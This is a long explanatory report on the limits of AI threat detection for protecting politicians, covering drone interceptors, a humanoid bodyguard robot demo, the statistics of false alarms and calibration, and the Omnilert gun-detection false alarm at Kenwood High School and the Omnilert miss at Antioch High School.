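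A small drone near a president is harder to judge. It may carry explosives, or it may belong to a hobbyist, a news crew or the police, and any of these drones can fly slowly and hover. In July 2026, FedScoop reported in *Subpar Secret Service drone defense flagged in Trump assassination attempt report* that federal agencies and their local partners had seized more than 600 drones from restricted airspace around World Cup games. Presumably most of the pilots were careless and meant no harm. Radar can show that a drone is in restricted airspace, but not whether its pilot intends an attack.

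The Secret Service's newest defense against drones is an interceptor, guided by AI and radar, that catches them in a net. Matthew Quinn, then the agency's deputy director, presented it to CBS in October 2026. In CBS News' *Secret Service's deputy head says drone swarms are a "huge problem"*, he said of swarms, "I'd love to tell you the swarm problem is solved. It's not." Catching drones one at a time works poorly against twenty arriving together. The guidance lets the machine follow and catch a drone, but CBS did not report who decides that the drone is hostile. If the target turns out to be harmless, such as a wedding photographer's drone, a net does less damage than a missile and is likely to drop less debris on the crowd, so the operator can launch it with less certainty.

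Sources disagree about how far the interceptor is in service. CBS lists it as part of the agency's arsenal, but *Secret Service No. 2 Just Resigned* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, relays a RealClearPolitics report that technical problems have prevented or delayed its full introduction. The interceptor, called the DroneHunter, comes from Fortem Technologies. The broadcast did not mention that Quinn had been a senior vice president at Fortem before he returned to the agency. He announced his resignation five days after the broadcast. His past job is a reason to discount his enthusiasm for the interceptor, but hardly a reason to discount his admission about swarms, which was not in the seller's interest.

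The same broadcast reported that the Secret Service had used electronic jamming to bring down a drone at the Army-Navy football game in December 2025, which Trump attended. According to RealClearPolitics' unnamed sources, the drone was the agency's own. They allege that a "trigger happy" tactical unit failed to check with the team flying it, and celebrated before finding out. The claim is unproven, but if it is true, the detection and jamming worked and people misidentified the drone. An automatic interceptor would have made the same mistake unless someone had given it the flight plans of friendly drones or a signal to recognise them by.

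Detection systems can also miss threats for mundane reasons, such as faulty equipment and poor training. On 13 July 2024, Thomas Crooks flew a drone for more than eight minutes over the site in Butler, Pennsylvania, where he would shoot at Trump later that day. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the Secret Service never detected the flight because its counter-drone system wasn't working. FedScoop reports that the only operator had received about 20 minutes of informal training, which did not cover malfunctions, and that the manufacturer had few staff working that weekend. It took several hours to fix the system, which needed a replacement ethernet cable.

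Jamming will also become less useful. Güngör (2026) reports that the Secret Service has named drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, and so-called dark drones, as part of an evolving threat. A cable-controlled drone doesn't need a radio signal from its pilot, so it has to be physically intercepted. That gives more reason to automate the chase, since a human pilot may struggle to catch a small drone in the seconds available, though a person could still decide which drone to chase.

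### The robot bodyguard

On 21 October 2026 the Chinese company Unitree Robotics released a one-minute video of the H2-X Kung Fu Legend Guardian, a humanoid robot intended for security, personal protection and rescue. In the video, the robot kicks and punches cars in a scrapyard and jumps from a four-metre platform. It also steps between a woman and someone brandishing a weapon, pulls a pedestrian out of the path of a car, and lifts the front of another car off a trapped victim. According to Asianet Newsable's *Unitree H2-X Humanoid Robot Can Do Kung Fu, Flip in the Air*, the victim was a dummy and the protection scenes were rehearsed.

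The video is decent evidence that the robot is strong and agile, but not that it can recognise an attacker. ETV Bharat's *Unitree's New 'Kung Fu Robot' Wants To Protect Users From Danger* (2026) notes that the company did not make clear whether the robot acted by itself or followed a planned routine, or say whether it can spot threats or respond safely in unplanned situations. The robot may also have been controlled remotely. Newsbomb's *Ήρθε το πρώτο ρομπότ-σωματοφύλακας* reports that when reporters asked for more information, a company spokesperson referred them to the video. Unitree has given no price or release date, and TechRadar's *Unitree reveals its H2-X bodyguard robot* (2026) calls the video more of a technology demonstration than a product launch. If the scenes followed a script, the robot made no threat judgment, because the attacker was decided in advance.

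Unitree does have some relevant software. A month earlier it had announced an AI model that lets its humanoids spar by themselves, punching, blocking and dodging. Blocking a punch requires fast perception and good timing. But the opponent in a sparring match is already identified and has agreed to fight, while a bodyguard has to find one attacker among several hundred people who have come to shake hands.

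A more basic difficulty is that the video ends with a warning to stay at least two to three metres away from the robot while it is in action. Bodyguards work within reach of the person they protect, because they may have to push her down, cover her with their own bodies or drag her to a car. Secret Service agents shielded Trump on the stage at Butler after the shots. A robot that keeps three metres away cannot do any of this, and an attacker running at six metres a second would cross the gap in half a second. Unitree's own scene of the rescued pedestrian breaks the rule, since the robot has to take hold of her.

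The warning may be ordinary caution about a machine that dents cars, and better safety engineering might shorten the recommended distance. For now, though, a false alarm could be more dangerous with a robot than with a human guard. A human guard can step in front of an autograph hunter with little risk of hurting him. The H2, on which the new robot is based, is 1.8 metres tall and weighs about 70 kilograms. If such a machine lunged into a crowd by mistake, it could injure the autograph hunter, the people beside him and the politician, all of whom would be well inside the recommended distance. Even its mildest response would therefore require more certainty about the threat than a human guard's, apart from the question of whether a robot may use force to protect anyone.

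It is also unclear whose injuries the designers would take into account. Quinn told CBS that on a presidential detail the priority is the president and no one else, including the agency's own personnel. A human guard who accepts that rule will still usually hesitate before knocking over a child. Software designed only to keep the client alive would not take the child's safety into account unless someone had programmed it to.

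### What protection teams do that these machines do not

Most protective work happens before an attacker comes within reach. Secret Service officials say they treat a reported threat as potentially credible until investigators establish whether the person has the intent, means and ability to carry it out. Police1's *How the Secret Service investigates threats before they become attacks* describes how investigators compare the threat with earlier cases, search criminal and intelligence databases, and interview people around the suspect, including doctors and therapists. Local police may already know the suspect, and can often tell whether he is planning an attack, drunk or having a mental health crisis. If he is in crisis, treatment may end the danger before he gets near the president.

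These investigators do not work from a description of a typical assassin, because they have not found one. Lina Alathari, who heads the agency's National Threat Assessment Center, said in July 2026 that 25 years of research on attackers had shown "no one specific profile", according to Güngör. The most common motive was a grievance against a person, an idea or an ideology.

Picking out an attacker by sight is a serious problem for a robot, because attackers vary and a great many harmless people have grievances. An active protection system works because missiles resemble one another and little else. Software trained on the appearance of past assassins would raise false alarms about people who looked like them, and would miss the next assassin if he did not.

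Attackers may still give warning before they act. CBS News' *Secret Service warns of sharp rise in threat levels* (2026) lists signs that agents look for, including obsessive fixation, escalating grievances, stalking, paranoia, suicidality and an unusual interest in violence. But these develop over weeks or months, in letters, online posts and conversations with relatives. By the time an attacker is standing in the crowd, he may look like everyone else there. A robot beside the politician has only a few seconds of video of him and no record of the earlier signs.

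AI may therefore be more useful to investigators than to agents on the rope line. Chris Kraft, the Secret Service's head of AI, says in *AI offers Secret Service unique mission enhancements, official says* (Graham, 2026) that it can help find "correlations between seemingly disparate information". The agency opened roughly 10,000 protective cases between January and July 2026, and software could help investigators decide which to read first. A false alarm at that stage could still harm someone by bringing agents to their door or putting their name on a list, but an investigator has time to talk to the person and discover the mistake.

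Simple machines also help at the event itself, where they can screen people without judging intent. Everyone walks through a metal detector, so agents do not need a profile to decide whom to check. At the Washington Hilton in 2026, agents stopped an armed man at a checkpoint outside the White House Correspondents' Dinner, about 120 yards from the podium. The distance mattered as much as the detector because it gave people time to respond. Planners choose such distances again for every visit. Secret Service director Sean Curran told reporters that if the president goes to the same site 100 times, an advance team goes there 100 times, because the surroundings change.

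Human teams can also fail badly. At Butler, warnings from local police never reached the Secret Service's counter-snipers because the two agencies could not radio each other directly. CBS News' *One year after Butler assassination attempt, Secret Service bolsters security with drones* (2025) reports that the Secret Service has since bought mobile command posts, at up to $1.5 million each, that let it communicate with local police. The agency is also short of people, and an inspector general found its counter-sniper team staffed 73 percent below the necessary level. A patrol robot could ease the shortage by taking over an agent's night patrol of a fence, provided no agent has to accompany it.

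## How detectors make errors and why most alerts can be false

A robot that replaces a guard on night patrol records hours of video in which almost nothing happens, so software usually has to choose what a person looks at. A detector is a program that marks objects such as guns, people or drones in images. Because attackers are extremely rare among the people a camera records, even a very accurate detector can raise a hundred false alarms for every attacker it finds.

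### From pixels to an alert

Most detectors are neural networks, programs that use millions of adjustable numbers to turn the colour and brightness values of a picture's pixels into boxes and labels for the objects in it. Developers train a network on pictures in which people have already drawn boxes around guns or pedestrians, adjusting its numbers until its boxes and labels come close to the human ones. The network learns whatever patterns separated the guns in the training pictures from everything else, without being given a definition of a gun. A dark phone held at arm's length may share some of those patterns, so the network may label it a gun.

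For each part of a new picture that may contain an object, the network calculates a raw number for every kind of object it was trained to recognize, then converts these numbers into scores between 0 and 1. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains one common formula, which raises the constant e to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the scores add up to 1 as probabilities do. Most object detectors calculate each score separately, according to *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), so the same part of the picture could score 0.7 as a pistol and 0.6 as a phone.

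*Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (Mandal, Patra and Mahant, 2026), a small project at an Indian university, gives a clear example of the rest of the chain. The network looks for guns, knives and blunt objects such as iron rods. If a score exceeds the threshold, the system saves a few seconds of video from around that moment and passes it to a vision-language model, which interprets pictures and answers in words. The model describes what the person is doing, and the system grades the threat from low to critical and emails an alert. Mandal and colleagues measured how well the network found the objects, but not how often the threat grade was right.

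People choose the threshold, often without much thought. Common evaluations fix it at 0.3 or 0.5, as *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) notes. A stricter threshold removes real detections along with false ones. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) reports tests of a fire and smoke detector on 4,306 still images. Without filters, the detector raised an alarm for 89.7 percent of the images with fire or smoke and for 19.4 percent of those without. Stricter filters for score, size and colour cut the false alarm rate to 8.9 percent, but they also cut the detection rate to 53.6 percent.

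More information can reduce both false alarms and missed detections, or reduce one while barely affecting the other. When Dumitru and Spînu used video and required a detection to persist over several frames, false alarms on harmless clips fell from 13 of 25 to 1 of 25, and the system still caught 23 of 24 fires. A reflection that resembles a flame in one frame may not in the next. The method adds little delay, since ten frames of ordinary video last a third of a second. It helps less against mistakes that persist, since an umbrella that looks like a rifle will probably keep looking like one while its owner holds it at the same angle.

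### Why a score of 90 percent is not a 90 percent chance

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. About 80 percent of the boxes with a score of 0.8, for example, should be correct. The formulas that produce the scores do not ensure this. In one example from *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, a vehicle-detection network was overconfident in both directions, giving scores too close to 0 and 1. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that object detectors based on neural networks have been found to be miscalibrated even on images similar to those they were trained on.

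Developers can correct the scores by comparing them with the detector's record on labelled pictures. This helps considerably, but it does not guarantee any particular miss rate, because an object that the detector overlooks has no score to correct.

Calibration also depends on how common guns were in the pictures used for it. Suppose that half of the candidate objects in those pictures were guns, and that 90 of every 100 objects scoring 0.9 really were guns. A score of 0.9 then multiplies the odds of a gun by nine, from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1. In a station where one candidate object in 10,000 is a gun, the odds before scoring are 1 to 9,999. If guns and harmless objects still get the same scores as before, a score of 0.9 raises the odds to 9 to 9,999, which is a probability of less than 0.1 percent, even though the screen would still show "gun, 90%".

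### How rare threats produce mostly false alarms

Alert precision, the share of alerts that are about real threats, depends on three numbers. Let b be the base rate, the share of people who are attackers; d the share of attackers the system detects; and f the share of harmless people who set it off. Among N people there are N × b attackers, who cause N × b × d correct alerts. The N × (1 − b) harmless people cause N × (1 − b) × f false ones. Dividing the correct alerts by all the alerts removes N and gives Bayes' rule for this case:

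precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

In an invented example, a system screens 100,000 people, one of whom is an attacker. It detects 95 percent of attackers and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. The 99,999 harmless people cause about 100 false alarms, and the attacker causes 0.95 correct alerts on average. The precision, or share of alerts that are correct, is 0.95 / 100.95, or 0.94 percent. A guard who responds to an alert will find a harmless person about 99 times in 100, even though the system raises no alarm for 99.9 percent of harmless people.

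Better detection of attackers barely changes this, while fewer false alarms change it a great deal:

| Attackers detected | False-alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 people | Alert precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 100 | 0.94% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 0.99% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 10 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.001% | 1 | 49% |

Precision also rises if the system examines a group in which attackers are more common. If one person in 1,000 were an attacker, the first system in the table would reach 49 percent precision with the same software. Investigators who start from reported threats have this advantage over a camera pointed at a crowd.

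The same system is much more likely to be right when it raises no alert than when it raises one. A person who triggers no alert has about one chance in two million of being the attacker, mostly because attackers are rare. Even a broken camera that never raised an alert would be right about 99,999 people in 100,000.

For the same reason, precision measured in a laboratory is a poor guide to precision in use. The unfiltered fire detector that Dumitru and Spînu tested had a precision of 84.2 percent on a test set in which more than half the images showed fire or smoke. If only one image in 1,000 did, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of under 0.5 percent. Their weapon detector reached a precision of 94.3 percent on 2,191 images, but all except 444 of those contained a weapon. That is about four in five, a larger share than almost any camera in use would record.

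Even a perfect gun detector could give mostly false warnings of an attack, because people other than attackers carry guns. Suppose that 20 armed plain-clothes officers are guarding the crowd of 100,000 and that the attacker is the only other person with a gun. The detector would raise 21 alerts, and only one would be about a threat. Its precision would be 100 percent for guns but less than 5 percent for attackers.

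Cameras make the problem worse because they judge the same scene over and over. A network of 7,000 cameras, each making one decision a second for ten hours a day, would make 252 million decisions a day. If one decision in ten million were a false alarm, the network would produce about 25 false alarms a day, and at a rate of 0.1 percent it would produce 252,000. A seller's error rate therefore means little unless the seller says whether it is per person, per picture or per day. The errors would come in clusters, since one misleading object can set off the same camera every second, and most systems merge such repeats into a single alarm.

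Whether 25 false alarms a day is too many depends on who receives them. Each camera would raise one about once every nine months, so a guard who watches a single entrance might find the system excellent. A police force that sent armed officers to every alarm in the network would make about 9,000 armed visits a year to people who had done nothing.

### When an alert justifies action

An alert with a precision of 1 percent can still be useful, because some responses are cheap. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, c_FA the cost of acting against someone harmless, and c_miss the cost of failing to act against a real attacker. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FA, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × c_miss. Acting is better when the second cost is larger than the first, which happens when

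p > c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss)

Suppose missing an attack is 10,000 times as bad as having a guard glance at a screen. The guard should then look whenever the probability of an attack exceeds about 0.01 percent. In the invented example, the probability is 0.94 percent, which is far above that threshold.

Shooting requires a higher probability that the person is an attacker. If killing a harmless person is as bad as letting an attacker kill one, that probability has to exceed 50 percent. If the attacker would kill ten people, it has to exceed 9 percent, which is still almost ten times the probability after an alert. An alert alone would be enough only if missing the attack were more than 105 times as bad as shooting a harmless person.

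A bomb in a packed station could be that bad, but the rule compares only two options, and guards almost always have others. They can look again, question the person, move the politician or clear the area. Each of these either improves the evidence or reduces the harm an attack could do, and is much less harmful than killing someone. The rule also combines harms to different people into a single total. Applying it to every such alert would mean killing about 105 harmless people for each attacker stopped. Few people would accept that policy, and a law that allows deadly force only when necessary would presumably forbid it.

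The formula assumes that acting against a real attacker prevents all the harm. If the response often fails, a higher probability of attack is needed to justify it. The formula also requires a true probability, which a detector's score seldom is. A default threshold of 0.5 would be right only if the scores were calibrated for the place of use and a false alarm did exactly as much harm as a miss, which is hardly ever true of weapons.

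### Tests of weapon, person and drone detectors

Recent laboratory results vary widely, and much of the variation comes from the test pictures. The weapon detector built by Dumitru and Spînu found 90.2 percent of the weapons in its test set. Its training included pictures of phones, wallets, banknotes and cards, to teach the network that these are not weapons. Rastogi (2025) points out in *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* that everyday objects are a known source of false alarms.

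The detector of Mandal and colleagues did worse, with a precision of 85.7 percent, and missed about a quarter of the objects. It detected guns much better than knives or blunt objects. Guns look more alike, and there were only 336 pictures of blunt objects, taken from 15 scenes filmed with a phone. If frames from the same scene were in both the training and test sets, the test was easier than detecting objects on a new street would be.

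Detecting weapons under clothing requires other sensors. For *DEF-YOLO* (2025), 25 volunteers hid knives, guns, cleavers and scissors in their clothes and posed in front of a thermal camera, which can show a cool object against a warm body. *DEF-YOLO* calls the result the largest collection of thermal images for detecting concealed weapons. A crowd in winter coats would be a harder test than volunteers in shirts and thin jackets.

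Detectors score much lower on unfamiliar pictures. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors on 3,316 frames of people and vehicles, filmed at military sites in France and Norway. None of the detectors had seen this footage or been trained on military images. They were scored on average precision, which combines the share of boxes that are correct with the share of objects found, across all thresholds. A perfect detector would score 100 percent, and the best one here scored 29.3. People who appeared large in the picture were the easiest to detect, with scores of around 60 percent on a stricter version of the measure. No detector scored above 10 percent on small objects seen from the air.

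These figures somewhat understate how useful the detectors would be. Some boxes counted as wrong because they left out the barrel of a tank's gun, though a soldier would still find it useful to know that the tank was there. But Liezenga and colleagues also made the test easier by putting tanks, vans and buses into a single class of vehicles, and they acknowledge that a human operator would have to assess how threatening each one was. They conclude that detectors for military use still need training on military pictures, which are scarce.

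A detector trained only on pictures that contain a target can be very bad at recognising an empty scene. In *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested three programs that find camouflaged objects. Two were built on the assumption that every picture contains one, and they reported a hidden object in about 95 percent of pictures of plain background and in every picture of an ordinary, uncamouflaged object. The third, whose developers had also collected pictures without hidden objects, still reported one in 20 percent of the plain backgrounds and 78 percent of the pictures of ordinary objects. After retraining with such pictures included, the first two raised false alarms on about 8 percent of the plain backgrounds. A program that Chen and colleagues designed for the purpose did best, at 5 percent. Many of the hidden objects were insects and other animals,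 so the figures may not carry over to soldiers. But reconnaissance robots mostly film places where nobody is hiding, and at a 5 percent error rate, a robot that checked one picture of such a place every second would raise 180 false alarms an hour.

Drones are hard to detect because they are small and resemble birds. *WorldUAV* (2026) describes several standard test sets. In Anti-UAV, the drone covers on average about 0.1 percent of the picture, or a square about 45 pixels wide in a full high-definition frame. The Drone-vs-Bird challenge adds sun glare, moving cameras and birds that the detector has to ignore. Labelled pictures of real drones are scarce, so *SimD3* (Pandat, Muvva and colleagues, 2026) presents artificial ones that include birds and drones with payloads. A modified detector did better than the standard version on these pictures and on other data sets.

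One of the collections that *WorldUAV* describes has separate labels for "drone" and "malicious drone". The second label includes drones that carry potentially hazardous payloads. A detector trained on those labels would output a judgment about intent as if it were a visible feature like rotors or wings.

### Vision-language models and simple visual mistakes

Vision-language models may help with some of these problems because they can consider the whole scene and explain their answers. Published tests are encouraging but modest. In *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a model on a patrolling robot was right in 114 of 125 trials, or 91.2 percent. In *Frugal Federated Learning for Violence Detection* (2025), models with no special training for detecting violence performed well on one collection of surveillance clips and worse on another,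 so buyers cannot assume that a good result will hold for their own cameras.

The models have improved since 2025. The best evidence on their everyday reliability is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to answer every variant of a question correctly every time. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

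Inconsistency is a particular problem for surveillance, where the software answers the same question about nearly identical pictures thousands of times a day. An error rate of 2 to 4 percent would also be 20 to 40 times the false-alarm rate in the invented example of 100,000 people. This comparison is partly unfair to the models, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and most pictures of an empty corridor are easier. The models are improving quickly, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam within six months. Still, the models' weakness is in reading pictures, and a threat judgment based on a misread picture will be wrong however well the model reasons.

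### What changes on a moving robot

Most of the weapon pictures in these tests show the weapon fairly clearly, but a robot often films it from far away. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Videos* (Das, 2025) gives the tiny size of guns in wide views as a main reason why detection in video remains difficult. If a camera has a 60-degree field of view and a picture 1,920 pixels wide, a pistol 20 centimetres long, seen from the side, spans about 33 pixels at ten metres and 11 at thirty. Many detectors, including those of Mandal and colleagues and of Dumitru and Spînu, work on pictures only 640 pixels wide, which leaves fewer than 4 pixels for the pistol at thirty metres. Zooming in or analysing the picture in sections helps, but the first narrows the view and the second needs more computing. A man running towards a bodyguard at six metres a second is five seconds away at thirty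 metres, when the pistol is too small to recognise, and less than two seconds away at ten metres, when it becomes recognisable.

Walking robots also shake their cameras. *OneOcc* (2025) found that the gait of a four-legged robot smears distant objects, mainly up and down. Small robots can be worse than large ones because they take quicker steps; *Monocular Person Localization under Camera Ego-motion* (2025) describes violent camera movement when a small robot dog crosses rough ground. The navigation system in *LOVON* (2025) replaces a blurred frame with the last clear one. That works well for finding a chair, but a robot watching a man's hands would be judging an old picture, possibly from just before he drew something from his pocket.

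Darkness adds to the blur because the camera must either collect light for longer or amplify a weak, noisy signal. Thermal cameras avoid this problem but lose the colours and markings that help identify a person. People and objects are also often partly hidden by a coat, a car door or a crowd. Developers have little military footage for testing this. *Tracking the Unseen* (2026) reports that no public military video collection includes severe occlusion, and its own test material includes film scenes with actors playing soldiers.

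Some people deliberately hide from detectors, for example by camouflaging their vehicles. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) explains that camouflaged vehicles in close-up pictures usually remain visible but lose the details that distinguish one model from another. A detector may therefore find the vehicle but misidentify it. Opponents can also deceive detectors in other ways, and a test without attempts at deception cannot measure how often they would succeed.

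Finally, robots go to places their developers have never seen. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a detector's confidence scores often become unreliable in such places, and wrong detections can get high scores while correct ones get low scores. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector whose developers tuned its thresholds on one set of images and tested it on another. Most of its errors were misses. Misses are dangerous because operators notice false alarms and complain about them, but when a detector starts to overlook people, operators only see fewer alerts.

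A protection team can measure some of the detector's errors at each new site. If the team runs the detector there the day before a visit, when nearly everyone in view is harmless, almost every alert will be a false alarm, and the team can count them. To measure misses, the team has to send colleagues with dummy weapons past the robot, at the distances and in the light it expects during the visit.

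## The record of automated weapon detection in public places

Schools, transit systems and police forces in the United States already use automated weapon detection on the public. Nearly all the evidence of how it performs comes from fixed equipment, such as wall cameras, door scanners and rooftop microphones. Some of this evidence applies to patrol robots, which would also film very few armed people. Most of their alerts would therefore be false, and would pass through the same chain of reviewers, supervisors and police officers. Detection rates are less applicable, because a robot's camera shakes and films unfamiliar places, while a fixed camera holds still and films the same background every day. However, a robot can also move closer and look again.

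### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

The best-documented false alarm happened outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The county's schools search their security video for visible firearms with Gun Detect, a program from the Virginia company Omnilert. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district introduced it in 2023 and now runs it on more than 7,000 cameras. Omnilert's staff review the pictures that the software flags and forward the suspicious ones. The district's safety office then validates or cancels each alert, and is supposed to call the police only for those it validates. Principals and some other staff also receive the alerts, but only for information.

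Taki Allen, 16, was waiting with three friends for a ride home from football practice. He had a bag of Doritos from his coach. According to the students' legal complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the software flagged the bag with 90 percent confidence, and Omnilert's reviewers approved the alert. The alert went to five people in the school system and ten in the county police at 7:04 p.m., according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet.

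By 7:06 two of the district's safety officials and a police sergeant had looked at the picture, recognised a bag of chips and cancelled the alert. The system automatically sent a cancellation notice to everyone who had received the alert.

At 7:17 the principal, Kate Smith, reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school and sent him a screenshot of Allen. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, reports that she had written the object "might not" be a weapon. Because school hours were over, the officer called the local precinct and forwarded the picture. The first patrol car arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Smith told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

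Nobody had found new evidence of a gun during those six minutes. The message no longer included the principal's doubt or the conclusion of the three officials who had cancelled the alert. The students also allege that the responding officers had the picture but failed to review it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*.

At least six police cars came. According to the complaint, officers ordered the four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them, and searched them and their belongings. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that the officers detained all four but searched only one. The officers found no gun. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* quotes one officer telling the students that "AI is not the best" and another thanking them for not running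 away, because that "would have been a real problem". If one of the boys had panicked and run, an officer who believed he was armed might well have shot him.

The principal and the school's officer then joked by text message about the bag of chips, according to the complaint. A month later Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had found him.

### What the inspector general found

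In November 2025, Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported on weapon alerts in the county's schools. It found that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). The New Republic and the lawsuit both describe the finding more broadly, as about 99 percent of alerts being false positives. Some of the alerts that did not require police notification concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A detector that flags a replica pistol has arguably done its job, even though nobody is in danger, and a call to the police does not prove that there was a real gun.

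The inspector general also found that Omnilert's monitoring had already filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged. Together, the two figures mean that of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four led to a call to the police. Sending officers to every flagged object would have been unworkable, so the software was usable only because reviewers discarded nearly everything it flagged.

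The Banner reports only that staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. Lon Engel, one of the students' lawyers, told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. If that is an average over the whole year, it comes to nearly 8,800 in two years, which is consistent with the Banner's figure. Omnilert's reviewers would have to look at about 300 flagged objects a day to pass on 12. But Engel's figure comes from one side in a lawsuit, and he may have been counting only school days.

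People disagree about what the software reacted to. Omnilert blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general concluded that the software had responded mainly to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip or pocket with something sticking out slightly beyond the fingers. Matthews adds that the object's reflectiveness contributed. If so, the software might react similarly to many people taking a phone out of a pocket.

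Omnilert maintained that the picture closely resembled a gun, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. Allen, who said the police had shown it to him, thought it looked like a bag of chips. The Banner reported that the company declined to release the picture, citing its privacy policy. The three officials who quickly cancelled the alert evidently agreed with Allen.

The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias in the software, reasoning that it considers moving objects and not a person's race or gender. All four students are Black, and Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, told WMAR-2 News in *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* that he still believed the system picked out Black people. The inspector general's reasoning is good evidence that the software does not use race as a criterion, but weaker evidence that errors are equally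 common for everyone. A detector that ignores race could still make more mistakes about people with dark skin, for example if it had trouble separating a dark object from a dark hand. Investigators could test this by comparing false-alarm rates for people of different races filmed in similar conditions.

A finding about software also cannot settle whether the people involved were biased. Davis asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white. Engel answered "Probably not" when a reporter asked him whether the same communication failures would have happened if the four students had been white.

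The findings about training and procedure are the most useful to anyone planning to use such a system. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching Omnilert on, but it produced no attendance records and had given nobody individual training. According to UA.News, the principal had received no training on the system. The alerts were also easy to misread, because someone who opened the picture on a phone and zoomed in on the student's hand could overlook the text message cancelling the alert.

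The inspector general recommended training staff and police twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The number of recipients matters because anyone who sees an alert can act on it, including people who aren't responsible for checking it. Ten of the 15 recipients at Kenwood were police employees, yet none stopped the armed response. The inspector general also warned that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

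The district accepted the recommendations and retrained administrators and its police partners that November. On 7 November, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, police searched Parkville High, another school in the district, and found no weapon. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the search as another incident allegedly involving Omnilert.

### The lawsuit and the replies

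The four students sued on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee, the civil-rights group representing the students. The students want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using Gun Detect or comparable systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, so a victory would not necessarily end the use of such software. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

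Omnilert's tone has changed since the incident. In 2025 the company said the system had "operated as designed". In 2026 it told WMAR-2 News that what happened to the students should not have happened and it was truly sorry for their fear. It added that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled.

Safety officials caught the error within two minutes, which supports Omnilert's position. But Omnilert's own reviewers had approved the picture, and the inspector general found that the alert system's design could contribute to people missing a cancellation.

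The company also said it forwards anything that could be a firearm because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". A parent might agree with this reason for setting a low threshold. But a low threshold also makes the safety of harmless students depend on how well the people who receive the alerts handle them.

The school district told WMAR-2 News it had no comment on the lawsuit. But a spokeswoman said in TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) that the district uses Omnilert in all its schools as part of a "multi-tiered approach" to safety. In 2025 Myriam Rogers, then the superintendent, also defended the software, saying it was supposed to send an alert for people to examine.

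The police also declined to comment on the lawsuit. According to The Banner, they said after the incident that the officers responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". Even if this is true, much of the danger to the boys already existed when the call went out, because officers who expect an armed suspect will often draw their guns.

### A shooting that the cameras missed

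Nine months before the Kenwood alert, the same company's software had failed to detect a real gun. On 22 January 2025 Solomon Henderson, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, fired ten shots in the cafeteria within 17 seconds. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded another student and then killed himself.

The software was active at the time, but Omnilert's vice president of marketing, Blake Mitchell, says in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* that Henderson did not brandish the weapon in view of any camera "running visual gun detection". He says the company has since recommended enabling detection on all eligible cameras where feasible. This suggests that some of the school's cameras may not have been running it.

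Lowering the threshold could not have prevented this miss, because the software had no picture of the gun to score. The school had no metal detectors at the entrance, and critics, including former school board member Fran Bush, say they probably would have found the gun.

A better-placed camera might not have saved anyone at Antioch, because the shooting was over in 17 seconds. Undark reports that such systems are said to alert the police less than five seconds after capturing an image, but at Kenwood officers took about two minutes to arrive after they were dispatched. An alert would have helped mainly if Henderson had shown the gun well before he fired, or if it had given students elsewhere time to lock their doors.

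In May 2026, a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. Matthews reports that the student accuses Omnilert of not adequately disclosing how camera placement, lighting, distance and a weapon's visibility limit detection. No court has upheld the accusation.

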